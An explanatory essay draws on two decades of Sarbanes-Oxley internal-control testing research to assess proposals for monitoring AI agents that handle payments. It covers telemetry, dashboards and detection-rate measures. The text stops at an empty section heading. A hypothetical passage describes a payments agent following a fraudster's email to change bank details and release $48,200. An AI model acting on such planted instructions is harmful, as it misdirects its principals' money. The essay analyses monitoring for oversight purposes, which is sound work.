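# What two decades of automated internal control testing reveal about monitoring AI agents

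## What control testing is, and what is proposed for AI agents

An internal control is a manual or programmed procedure meant to prevent errors or wrongdoing in an organisation, or to catch them in time. Section 404 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires US public companies to assess the controls over their published accounts every year. The larger companies have done so since late 2004, and most of them must also have an outside auditor examine the same controls. Companies and auditors have automated part of this work.

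Companies now also give financial tasks to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. Some consultants propose supervising these agents with methods familiar to internal auditors. The company would keep a live record of what each agent does, run automatic checks on that record, and show the results on a screen to the person responsible. Anyone building such monitoring can learn from the twenty-year history of control testing.

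### Controls over a payment

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a US group of accounting bodies, drew up a widely used framework for internal control in the early 1990s. The framework covers controls over a company's operations, legal compliance and financial reporting. Section 404 concerns only financial reporting, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audit firms, explains in *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*.

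Supplier payments show how such controls work. Many companies require a manager to approve any payment above a set amount before the money leaves. Many also separate duties, so the clerk who can change a supplier's bank details cannot release payments. A clerk who wants to redirect money to a friend's account therefore needs an accomplice. At the end of the month, someone not involved in paying invoices reconciles the books with the bank statement, comparing the two line by line and finding the reason for every difference.

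Approval and separation of duties are preventive controls, because they stop a bad payment before it happens. Reconciliation is a detective control, because it finds the bad payment afterwards. It helps only if someone follows up the difference in time to correct the accounts or recover the money. Companies usually need both kinds, but people can still get around them. Two clerks can collude to defeat the separation of duties, and a finance director can override almost any control by ordering a subordinate to make a false entry.

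### What Congress required

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a run of accounting scandals. The statute names two of the companies involved, Enron, which had used special purpose vehicles, and Global Crossing, which had swapped capacity on fibre-optic cables. These deals may have obscured the companies' true finances. According to Saylor Academy's *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, the scandals shook public confidence in the markets and cost investors billions of dollars when share prices collapsed.

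The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required every company that files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to keep cost-effective accounting controls. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) reports that nobody was sure what "cost-effective" meant, and that academics thought the vagueness weakened the rule considerably. In Ge and McVay's reading, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left the duty to maintain controls much as it was. It added duties to assess the controls and publish the result.

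Section 404(a) requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to give its own assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the company's audit firm to attest to that assessment and report on it. In practice, the auditor tests controls under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) and gives a separate opinion on whether they were effective. Management must confirm in writing that it did not use the auditor's tests as a basis for its own assessment.

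A related provision, section 302, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in the controls. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully signs a false certification can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

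The auditor's part has always been the contested one. It applies only to companies above certain size thresholds, and many recently listed companies are exempt. Cunningham (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that a reassessment of section 404(b) was "overdue". In May 2026 the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed narrowing the duty sharply. A company would need an auditor's report on its controls only if its publicly held shares were worth at least $2 billion for two years running and it had filed reports for five years. The SEC estimates that about 19% of public companies would meet that test today, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). The proposal would keep management's own assessment under section 404(a) for all companies.

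### Three grades of deficiency

The PCAOB grades control failures by severity. The lowest grade is a plain deficiency, which means that the control's design or operation does not allow staff to prevent or detect a misstatement in time in the normal course of their work. A deficiency in design means that a necessary control is missing, or that an existing one would not achieve its aim even if everyone followed it. A deficiency in operation means that staff do not carry out a properly designed control as intended, or that the person performing it lacks the authority or skill to do it properly.

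A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness, the most serious grade, is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught in time. A misstatement is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

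The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. If a single clerk can both change bank details and release large payments, the company may have a material weakness even if no money has ever been stolen. This makes it hard to check whether a grade was right. A material weakness with no known misstatement may be a correct warning or a false alarm, and the accounts alone are not enough to tell which. However, the PCAOB does treat a restatement, in which a company corrects a material error in accounts it has already published, as an indicator of a material weakness.

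Neither management nor the auditor can call a company's internal controls effective if there is even one material weakness, the most severe class of deficiency. Lesser deficiencies need not appear in the public report, and the auditor is not required to search for them. Studies of control failures that rely on public filings therefore mostly cover material weaknesses.

The control failures that companies disclose are often mundane. Ge and McVay read the disclosures of 261 companies that reported a material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, before section 404 took effect, and counted 493 separate problems. Poor separation of duties and faulty reconciliation recurred, and a shortage of qualified accounting staff was a common underlying cause. The definition of a material weakness was somewhat wider then, covering any "more than remote" likelihood of a material misstatement, so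 the count is not directly comparable with later ones.

### One control, tested

Suppose a company requires its finance manager to approve every supplier payment above $10,000. A tester first documents who approves the payments, in which system, based on which papers, and what record the approval leaves. The tester then usually checks this description with a walkthrough, following one payment from the arrival of the invoice to its entry in the accounts. The tester uses the same documents and systems as the staff and asks them at each step what they do and why.

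The tester next considers whether the control would work if a competent manager followed it every time. Here it might not, because a clerk could split a $15,000 invoice into two payments of $7,500, and neither would reach the manager. Unless another control covers that gap, the company has a deficiency in design that signed approvals can't fix.

If the design is sound, the tester checks whether the control worked in practice, using a sample of, say, 25 of the year's payments. The PCAOB ranks the available kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. Inspecting documents confirms only that the manager's electronic approval is on each payment, so a manager who approves the whole queue without reading it will always pass. To perform the control again, the tester checks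 the invoice, the order and the delivery note for each payment and works out whether the manager should have approved it.

If two of the 25 payments went out with no approval, the control may still be effective, because the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may not work every time. The tester finds out why the approvals were missed (perhaps the manager was on leave and nobody had named a deputy), considers whether to test more payments, and checks whether another control would have caught a large error anyway. The tester then grades any remaining deficiency.

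Who is told about a deficiency depends on its grade. An auditor reports all deficiencies to management in writing, and also reports significant deficiencies and material weaknesses to the audit committee. A material weakness that exists at year-end also goes into the annual report, where investors can read it. If the company repairs the control and shows that it works before year-end, the published conclusion can still be "effective".

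Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may not infer that a control works just because other audit work found no misstatements, so the control still has to be tested. There may have been no misstatements for the control to catch, or the control and the other work may both have missed the same one.

### What "automated" can mean

When a company says that it has automated its controls, it may mean any of three arrangements, and they provide quite different evidence.

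A company may have an automated control, which is a program that performs a check itself. For example, the accounting system compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and blocks payment if they disagree. The PCAOB generally regards such controls as lower risk than manual ones, provided that the company tightly restricts who can change the program. An auditor who has tested the program once, and can confirm that nobody has changed it since, may rely on that test the next year.

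A company may automate the test of a control. For example, a script can read every payment of the year and list those above $10,000 that lack an approval, or those where the same user changed the bank account and released the money. Checking every payment is an improvement on checking a sample of 25. But the script works only from what the systems record, so it can find a missing approval but can't detect one that was given without thought.

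Or it may have software that assigns tests to people, stores their screenshots as evidence, reminds late reviewers and records who signed off on what. The software may show that 96% of the year's tests are complete. That number measures how much of the paperwork is done, and it would be the same whether the tests had found forty failures or none, and whether or not the testers had looked hard.

### Who runs the checks, and what sets them off

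Automated checks that run at or near the time of a transaction have two names, depending on who runs them. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describes continuous monitoring as management's own ongoing review of whether controls work, and continuous auditing as the work of internal auditors, who are independent of the managers they assess. Both may use the same script, but they differ in who chooses the rules, who sees an alarm first, and who can turn it off. The IIA also wants internal auditors to test management's monitoring rather than trust its output.

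Alarms can come from exceptions or anomalies, though practitioners often call both anomalies. An exception, such as a $12,000 payment with no approval, breaks a stated rule. An anomaly breaks no rule but departs from the usual pattern. An example is a $9,900 payment, released at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, to a supplier that normally bills $900. Software can report an exception only if someone foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it. Anomaly detection takes less foresight because it needs only a picture of what is normal, but many of its alarms will have innocent explanations, such as the supplier having sold the company a new boiler.

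### The proposals for AI agents

Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) set out one version of the proposal in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, written for the consultancy PwC. They describe an unnamed technology company that runs agents on four business platforms, though the example reads more like an illustration than a documented case. One agent handles sales quotes, another posts revenue, a third buys outside services and a fourth updates staff commissions. Each has only the access it should have. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned after outside costs. No alarm had gone off, because every action was authorised and only the combination caused the problem.

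The proposed remedies begin with a full inventory of agents. Shared identifiers and central logging would let an auditor trace a transaction from start to final entry, and separation of duties would be judged across the whole chain of agents instead of system by system. The software that routes work between agents would come under the same controls as any important financial system. Continuous monitoring with set thresholds would replace periodic testing. The rationale is that periodic tests suit a control that behaves the same way each time, while an agent may act differently when its inputs or context change.

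That last argument is persuasive, and it undermines the PCAOB's reason for trusting an old test of an unchanged program, since an agent's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. The case for continuous monitoring as the solution is weaker. In the PwC example, a manual analysis of profit margins revealed the losses, and Acciarri and Sullivan give no figures on how often live monitoring would catch such a pattern. COSO published guidance on generative AI in 2026.

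Suppose a company gives one AI agent the work of its payments office. The agent matches invoices to orders and deliveries, updates suppliers' bank details, and releases payments, a combination of powers that few finance directors would give one clerk.

For each step, the agent's telemetry, the records it produces as it runs, would include the time, the model version, the document or message that prompted the step, the tool the agent used, and the data before and after. The records might show that at 10:42 the agent read an email from a supplier and replaced the account number on file, and that at 10:58 it released $48,200 to the new account. A control dashboard would summarise the records for the people responsible, with the number of payments that day, the share the agent matched without help, the number of changes to bank details, the number of alarms still open, and a green or red light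 beside each control.

Now suppose a thief wrote the email. The invoice was genuine, it matched the order, and the amount was within the agent's limit. The telemetry is complete and the dashboard shows no problems, but the company has lost $48,200. A rule that holds any payment to a recently changed account until someone has telephoned the supplier would have stopped this one, if somebody had written the rule and the person who got the alarm had made the call.

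Companies and their auditors have produced records of this general kind under section 404 since 2004: documented controls, samples, sign-offs, and more recently scripts and dashboards. Did that testing find failed controls, or did it mainly prove that testing had been done?

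## Choose a measure of success: did Sarbanes-Oxley testing find real failures?

In November 2024 the US department-store chain Macy's postponed its quarterly results after discovering false entries in its books. An employee who handled the accounts for small-parcel deliveries had been hiding delivery costs since late 2021. The hidden costs came to about $151 million, according to *Macy’s employee responsible for a $151 million accounting scandal made one mistake* (Lake, 2024).

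A retailer has to record delivery costs before the carriers' bills arrive, so at the end of each period someone estimates them and enters the amount in the books. A person briefed on Macy's investigation told the *Wall Street Journal* that an employee first understated these costs by mistake, then kept making false entries to hide it. Macy's said that nobody had stolen anything and that it had paid its suppliers in full.

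Macy's had controls over these entries. For the financial year that ended on 3 February 2024, about two years into the concealment, management concluded that the company's controls over financial reporting were effective. KPMG, the outside auditor, gave a clean opinion on them. In December 2024, management reassessed the controls as of the same date and reversed its conclusion, as Macy's (2024) disclosed in a quarterly report. It identified a material weakness in the design of the controls over manual entries for delivery costs and over the reconciliation of the sums still owed. The controls did not properly test whether supporting documents were reliable. Because the employee had falsified those documents, a reviewer could have compared every entry with them and found that they agreed.

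Management wrote only that it had identified the weakness while preparing the accounts for the quarter to 2 November 2024. According to The Daily Beast's *Macy’s Discovers Worker Hid Up to $154M in Expenses in Mystery Ploy*, the company would not explain how it caught the employee, and KPMG declined to comment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a control eventually worked or a colleague noticed something odd. Macy's (2025) reported that it had fixed the weakness by 1 February 2025, about seven weeks after disclosing it, and KPMG again gave a clean opinion.

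Whether this case counts as a failure of control testing depends on the measure. Macy's judged the errors in its earlier accounts immaterial, since correcting them took $2 million off a net income of $175 million for the first three quarters of 2023. The weakness in its controls was still material, because they could have let through a material error. A count of material restatements would leave Macy's out, and a count of clean opinions would have included it as a success until December 2024.

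### Detection rate and precision

Two ratios measure how well a test or monitor finds failures. The detection rate is the share of real failures it flags. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are real failures. Suppose ten of a company's controls fail during a year. If the testers flag eight controls, and six of those really failed, the detection rate is 60% (six of ten) and the precision is 75% (six of eight).

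Precision is easier to measure than the detection rate, because the company can investigate every alarm. The detection rate requires a count of all failures, including those nobody has noticed. Researchers who study section 404 have worked around this problem by starting from a list of failures that were discovered in a particular way. Their results differ widely, mostly because they start from different lists.

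### Starting from accounts that turned out to be wrong

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated (corrected) their published accounts and whose original errors Rice and Weber could link to weak controls at the time. For each company, they looked up the control report published with the wrong accounts. Every company had a material weakness when it published that report, so a conclusion of "effective" was a miss.

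Rice and Weber wrote in a 2011 summary of the study that only 32.4% of the companies had disclosed a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that the share fell over time. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, cites a 2023 study that found a similar share among companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on controls during the period of the error or the year before. They had given the other 66% a favourable opinion, which they revised after the problem became public.

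A weakness can go unreported because testers never found it, or because they found it and gave it a lower grade, which kept it out of the public report. Rice and Weber looked for signs of both. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for work other than the audit. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had reported control problems before, had recently changed auditor or management, or had an auditor who put in more effort. Rice and Weber concluded that incentives affected both whether weaknesses were found and whether they were disclosed, even though the law requires disclosure.

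Chan, Lee and Seow (2008), in *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, found a similar pattern in the first year of section 404. They compared 56 companies that reported a material weakness for 2004 only in an amended report with 344 that reported one in their original report. The companies that had to amend tended to be larger, to use a big audit firm and to have a higher proportion of that firm's fees go to non-audit work. Their audit committees also met less often. In this sample, 86% of companies reported a weakness in their original report, against Rice and Weber's 32.4%. Because the two samples were selected differently, the gap does not show that testing was far better in 2004. Most companies in Chan, Lee and Seow's sample were included because they reported a weakness promptly, whereas all of Rice and Weber's were included because they had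 published wrong accounts.

Rice and Weber's figure covers only weaknesses that led to a restatement, and they did not know whether it would hold for other weaknesses. They had particular doubts about the result for big audit firms, because an auditor also influences whether a restatement happens. If a big firm catches most of the errors that its clients' weak controls let through, those clients never restate, and the sample contains only the cases in which the firm missed both the weakness and the error.

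Hindsight may also make the testers look worse than they were. A restatement is an indicator of a material weakness, so a company that has just corrected its accounts would find it hard to argue that its controls were sound. GAO examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, a sample too small to represent all companies, and found that management had cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. Some of those controls might have passed a fair test beforehand. But hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole difference between roughly a third before a restatement and 93% after it, because the difference is so large.

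Meanwhile, the number of reported weaknesses was falling. Auditors found at least one material weakness in 472 of 2,854 control reports for 2004, or 17%, and in 290 of 3,992 for 2007, or 7%, according to *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015). Rice and Weber's evidence suggests that part of this fall occurred because companies were disclosing a smaller share of their existing weaknesses, though a company's board could easily read all of it as progress. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, or 20%, had reported a weakness before they announced the restatement. In a press release from the American Accounting Association, one of the three said that the paper went "a fair way" towards explaining the decline, and added that companies which disclosed their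 weaknesses fared worse for it.

### Starting from deficiencies that somebody had found

Bedard and Graham (2011) reached a much more favourable result for the testers in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*. They used audit firms' files, which include lesser deficiencies missing from public reports. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the unrepaired deficiencies, usually by testing controls, and managers had found the rest. Managers tended to rate a deficiency as less severe than the auditors did.

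The same testing can yield a detection rate of three-quarters by one measure and about a third by another. Suppose that 20 controls at a company are deficient at year-end. The auditors find six of them, the managers find two, and nobody finds the other 12. A researcher who reads the audit file will see eight deficiencies and correctly report that the auditors found 75% of them. Three of the 20 deficiencies later lead to errors in the accounts, which the company corrects after two years. The auditors or managers had flagged one of those three. A researcher who starts from the corrected errors will report that testing found 33%. The true detection rate was eight in 20, or 40%, which neither researcher can observe.

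Bedard and Graham's figure therefore measures how many of the known deficiencies were found by auditors and how many by managers. It doesn't measure the share of all deficiencies that testing finds. It probably also overstates the auditors' share, because it counts only deficiencies still unrepaired at year-end and so leaves out those that managers found and repaired earlier in the year.

The two studies also cover different kinds of failure. An audit file includes many small deficiencies, such as a missing signature or a former employee who can still log in, and a tester with a checklist will find most of them. A restatement usually starts from something more serious, and in some cases something a person has worked to hide, as at Macy's. Testing may well be good at finding small deficiencies and poor at finding serious or hidden ones, and an average over both kinds would not show this difference.

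Still, Bedard and Graham provide the best evidence that the testing found real failures. Auditors who tested controls found deficiencies that the company had not repaired, and rated them as more severe than the people responsible for the controls did. Much of this benefit is missing from the public record, and Rice and Weber could not count the restatements that companies avoided by making repairs before year-end.

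### Fraud after a warning

Donelson and colleagues collected 14,093 audit opinions on companies' internal controls for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Of these, 1,488 reported at least one material weakness. They then looked for fraud that became public within three years of each opinion, using settled shareholder lawsuits and enforcement cases brought by the SEC or the Department of Justice. They found 127 separate cases, over 90% of which named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

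Auditors often revise a control report once a fraud is known, and the revised report gives no advance warning of that fraud. Donelson and colleagues cite research showing that companies disclosed a material weakness after 88% of fraudulent restatements. They therefore counted a fraud only if it became public more than seven days after the auditor's opinion. The median gap was 464 days.

They also matched each company that had a material weakness with a company that had none but was similar in size, losses, growth, bankruptcy risk and other features, producing 1,406 pairs. Fraud later came to light at 2.49% of the companies with a weakness, 2.7 times the 0.92% rate among their matches (about 35 cases against 13). The comparison may make weakness reports look slightly more informative than they are, because the matches were an unusually clean group, with no material weakness in any year of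 the study.

The full sample gives rough estimates of the detection rate and precision. The table counts company-years, so a company's opinions for 2004 and 2005 appear separately, and a single fraud that follows both can be counted once for each.

| Auditor's opinion on controls | Fraud revealed within three years | No fraud revealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one material weakness | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 |
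| No material weakness | 189 | 12,416 | 12,605 |
| Total | 225 | 13,868 | 14,093 |

The precision is 36 out of 1,488, or 2.4%. The detection rate is 36 out of 225, or 16%.

The detection rate is usually given as higher, at nearly 30%. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* reported that 36 of the 127 frauds had followed the disclosure of a material weakness, and GAO repeats the figure. But the 36 appear to be company-years, while the 127 are separate cases. Donelson and colleagues refer to the 36 as frauds in one place, but they use 35 of them to calculate a rate of 2.49% among 1,406 company-years. The correlation they report between weaknesses and later fraud, 0.023, is also consistent with 36 out of 225 company-years with fraud. The like-for-like rate is therefore 16%, and it differs from the usual figure only because the denominator is 225 instead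 of 127.

These reports did carry some information. Auditors reported a weakness in 10.6% of all company-years, so reports issued at random would have flagged about 10.6% of the frauds, but the auditors flagged 16%. A clean opinion gave very little reassurance, however. The chance that a fraud would later be revealed was 1.6% for the average company-year and 1.5% after a clean opinion.

The 2.4% precision is the share of material weakness reports that preceded a fraud someone later exposed. A material weakness report does not allege fraud, and most of the other 1,452 reports were probably correct about the controls, so it would be wrong to treat them all as false alarms. Anyone measuring a monitor's precision has to decide first whether an alarm predicts a loss or only a broken control, because the same alarms can have a precision of 2% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

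In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, but only five of those cases included a reported weakness in the part of the accounts where the fraud was. Reports that mentioned only a fault in one process or account did not predict fraud. The link with fraud came entirely from weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as a shortage of competent accounting staff or poor control over entries in the general ledger. Donelson and colleagues think these company-wide weaknesses give senior managers an opportunity to commit fraud in whichever part of the accounts suits them.

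Alternatively, the weakness report may have led to the discovery of the fraud by attracting lawyers and regulators. Donelson and colleagues read the legal complaints in all 36 cases and found that only three mentioned the weakness. Their result held when they excluded those three. Companies with a weakness also scored more than twice as high on a measure of suspicious accounting that uses only the financial statements (1.41 against 0.60), so fraud itself was probably more common among them. None of this evidence covers undiscovered frauds. If many exist, the true detection rate could be lower or higher than 16%.

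The evidence is mixed on whether weakness reports give advance warning of ordinary restatements. Donelson and colleagues cite a study by Feng and Li, who found that companies with a material weakness had more than twice the restatement rate of other companies, even after excluding weakness reports that followed a restatement. GAO cites a 2024 report from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US auditors. That report found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

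These studies suggest that section 404 testing found real failures, including many that managers had missed or played down. But it led to public warnings of only about a third of the weaknesses behind later restatements, and of perhaps a sixth of later frauds. None of the studies compares automated with manual testing.

### What the testing cost

Control audits were expensive in the first years. *Fixing 404* (Grundfest, 2006) quotes the head of the PCAOB as admitting that the first round "cost too much", and argues that the rules could deliver a very large part of their benefits at a substantially lower cost. One study that GAO reviewed found that audit fees rose by more than 50% in a company's first year under section 404(b), for companies that came under it between 2004 and 2007. Fees rose by about 8% over the same period at companies already subject to it.

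The PCAOB replaced its original standard in 2007, partly to remove unnecessary procedures. GAO later studied 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. Auditors do not bill separately for control testing, so GAO could only infer its cost from changes in the total fee.

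Companies also spend money on their own testing. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, cited by GAO, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 a year on internal compliance, and those with ten or more averaged about $1.6 million. Small companies spend less in total but more in proportion to their size. Allen (2025) testified to Congress that the auditor's examination may also reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies of any size.

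The benefits are harder to measure in dollars. One approach is to compare companies that have the auditor's examination with companies that are exempt from it. The SEC found that in an average year between 2014 and 2016, 2.5% of small exempt companies, excluding recently listed ones, made a material restatement, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had to have the examination. The rate was 4.0% among recently listed companies, most of them young and also exempt, and 1.5% among the largest companies, which are not exempt. These groups differ in age, size and complexity, so the rates are weak evidence of the examination's effect. A company without an auditor testing its controls may also be slower to notice errors that it needs to restate.

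*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates the savings and costs of the exemption between 2007 and 2014. Exempt companies saved an estimated $388 million in audit fees. The estimated costs were about $719 million in lower earnings at companies that failed to repair weak controls, and about $935 million that share values had yet to fall because companies had failed to disclose control problems.

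On those figures, the exemption cost more than it saved. The fee saving is the most reliable figure, because it is the closest to a number that companies can look up in their accounts. Both costs depend on an estimate of how many exempt companies had unreported weaknesses, which is the same unknown denominator as before. The $935 million is also partly a transfer, because an investor who sells a share before the bad news gains what the buyer loses. The comparison gives reason to doubt that the examination was a waste of money, but it is too uncertain to show how much testing is worth paying for.

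One member of an audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the audit fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their inspections had stayed consistent. These figures don't include how many failures the auditors found in either year, so they can't show whether the company got anything for its money.

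### Measures for a programme that monitors agents

Cunningham urged Congress to make accurate financial reporting the "North Star" of the Sarbanes-Oxley regime again. For a company with an AI agent in its payments office, the equivalent goal is to pay the right suppliers the right amounts. The company should define a failure in those terms before its monitoring programme produces any results that it might want to defend. A failure might be any payment to the wrong account, for the wrong amount, or for goods that never arrived.

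Suppose the monitor raises 200 alarms over a year, and 30 of them are for wrong payments, worth $300,000 in total. Supplier complaints and the month-end reconciliation reveal another 20 wrong payments, worth $900,000. The dashboard is green at the end of ten of the twelve months, but four of those ten are later found to include a wrong payment that the monitor missed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
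|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong payments that the monitor flagged first, divided by all known wrong payments | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Detection rate by value | The same calculation in dollars | $300,000 of $1.2 million, or 25% |
| Precision | Alarms that were wrong payments, divided by all alarms | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Reversed verdicts | Green months that later proved to contain a missed failure, divided by all green months | 4 of 10, or 40% |

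The detection rate by value matters because a monitor may catch many small failures and miss a few large ones. The reversed verdicts are the equivalent of Macy's management changing an earlier conclusion in December 2024. If a company never revises old dashboard readings, its records will contain passing results that nobody has checked.

An alarm should count as a detection only if it came before anyone knew of the failure from another source. Otherwise the count will include alarms added afterwards, like the weaknesses companies report after a restatement. The company should also record how long each failure lasted before anyone found it. An alarm about a changed bank account is far more useful an hour before the payment than a month after it. At Macy's the false entries went on for almost three years, and a measure that ignored the delay would count their eventual discovery as a success.

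The 60% detection rate is almost certainly too high, because the denominator leaves out wrong payments that nobody has discovered. The rate would also rise to 100% if the company saved money by dropping the month-end reconciliation and ignoring suppliers' complaints, because the 20 missed payments would disappear from the count. A programme should therefore publish the number of known failures next to the rate, along with how each one was found. A rise in the rate means little if the other ways of finding failures have stopped, which is one reason to keep them.

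A detection rate based on few known failures is also imprecise. If a monitor catches 30 of 50 known failures, sampling error alone means its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. If it catches three of five, the range is about 23% to 88%, which is too wide to tell a good monitor from a poor one. A company with few known failures can get a larger sample by pooling data from several years or several similar agents, or by planting errors of its own.

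Someone other than the agent's owner should decide which alarms were real failures and how serious each one was. Bedard and Graham found that managers tended to underrate the severity of their own control deficiencies, and the manager who bought the agent has a similar reason to call a wrong payment minor. The grading rule should also stay the same from year to year, so that a change in the rule isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

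Most of the numbers that are easy to put on a dashboard measure activity, such as controls tested, hours spent, the share of the agent's actions that were logged, and alarms closed on time. A low figure is a good reason to worry, because nobody can find a failure in a week for which the log is missing, but a high figure is weak evidence that the monitoring works. For example, the $48,200 payment that the payments agent sent to a thief would count as one more action with a complete log.

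## Decide what to automate: fewer failures, less attention

Masli and colleagues (2010), in *Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology*, studied companies that installed software for their section 404 work between 2004 and 2006, the first years of the requirement. These companies later reported fewer material weaknesses than others. Their audit fees and the time their auditors took to finish both rose, but by less than at other companies.

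Much of what these products did was clerical, such as storing documents, assigning tests and recording sign-offs, although vendors sold them as tools for monitoring controls. Clerical help can make a control work better, because a manager who gets a reminder is less likely to forget the month-end reconciliation, and reported weaknesses would then fall. But they would also fall if the software only kept the files complete, so that testers stopped finding missing signatures, even though the company was preventing no more wrong payments than before.

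The lower fees don't settle the matter, since an auditor who finds the papers in order will finish sooner either way. The companies also chose to buy the software, and managers who buy control software early may already have been more careful about their controls. The study therefore gives some reason to think the software helped, but a fall in reported weaknesses does not by itself show better detection.

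### What 422 companies automated

Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, studied companies that automated their accounting work and their controls. Every quarter, US companies must disclose any change that materially affects their controls over financial reporting, whether it fixes a weakness or is routine. Ashraf searched these disclosures for terms such as "machine learning" and "process automation", and for any word containing "automat", then read each matching passage. Because the disclosure is compulsory, the method depends less on which companies choose to publicize their technology.

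He found 422 companies that introduced automation. In 2010, for example, JetBlue reported new automated controls over its customer loyalty programme. In 2018, Quintana Energy Services reported an automated process that stopped the same person from both creating and posting a general ledger entry. About half the companies did not say which part of their accounting they had automated. Of the 213 that did, 73 named expenses and payables, which is where an invoice agent would work.

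Companies rarely described the technology they used, so Ashraf could not distinguish machine learning from simple scripts. His data end in 2019, so little of what these companies installed could have resembled today's AI agents.

### What "61.8% lower odds" means

Ashraf found that the odds of a material weakness were 61.8% lower after a company automated. He compared each company with itself before and after automating, and allowed for changes that affected all companies in a given year and for features such as size, losses and acquisitions. In a simple comparison without these adjustments, companies that had automated reported slightly more material weaknesses than companies that had not, partly because both automation and weaknesses became more common over the period.

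The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A company with a 20% chance of a material weakness has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Cutting those odds by 61.8% leaves about 0.096, which is a chance of 8.7%, or 56% lower than before. So Radical Compliance's *Yes, Automating ICFR Helps, But…*, a practitioner's commentary on the study, slightly overstates the result when it calls these companies "62 percent less likely" to have a material weakness.

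In Ashraf's main model, the fall is 7.5 percentage points. This can be larger than the share of all company-years in his sample with a material weakness, about 5%, because the companies that automated had started in a much worse position. When Ashraf paired each of them with a similar company that never automated, the automating companies began about 22 points more likely to have a material weakness. Over the next two years, the gap narrowed by 17 points, to about 5.

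Many of these companies were probably automating to fix existing problems. A company that knows it has a material weakness will usually also hire accountants and consultants, and some companies would have fixed the problem without new software. The pairing did not account for earlier weaknesses, so it cannot remove this effect. Ashraf ran separate checks for it and reports that his conclusion held. Even so, a company whose controls are already sound should not expect a 61.8% improvement, because it has much less to fix.

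### Fewer failures or less searching?

Rice and Weber's results showed that the absence of reported material weaknesses is weak evidence that there are none. If people stop checking a process once it is automated, reported weaknesses will fall even if the number of failures stays the same.

The timing counts against this explanation. In the paired comparison, weaknesses fell within two years of automation, while Ashraf's two measures of oversight, audit fees and audit committee meetings, were still slightly above their earlier levels.

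Ashraf also found that after automation, the chance that a company would later restate a given year's accounts was 3.3 percentage points lower, and the chance of a shareholder lawsuit alleging securities fraud or similar violations was 3.4 points lower. These outcomes are better evidence than reported weaknesses, because a restatement corrects an actual error and a lawsuit comes from people outside the company. But both still depend on someone finding the error. An auditor who looks less closely will find fewer old errors to correct, and shareholders can't sue over an error that nobody has exposed.

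Among companies that automated expenses and payables, the chance of a material weakness in that area fell by 22 points. The equivalent falls in the other three areas Ashraf examined ranged from 13 to 31 points. This is consistent with the automation itself having caused the improvement. However, each comparison left out company-years whose only weaknesses were in other areas, so it cannot show whether weaknesses fell there too. People may also relax most about the process they have just automated.

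The same test gave weaker results for restatements. Companies that automated revenue accounting had clearly fewer restatements involving revenue, but for expenses and payables the estimated fall was 4 points, too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Ashraf attributes this to the small number of cases, which is plausible, but the evidence is still weakest in the area most relevant to an invoice agent.

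Automation probably prevented some failures in its first few years. The case is weaker for later years because oversight had declined by then.

### Oversight rose, then fell

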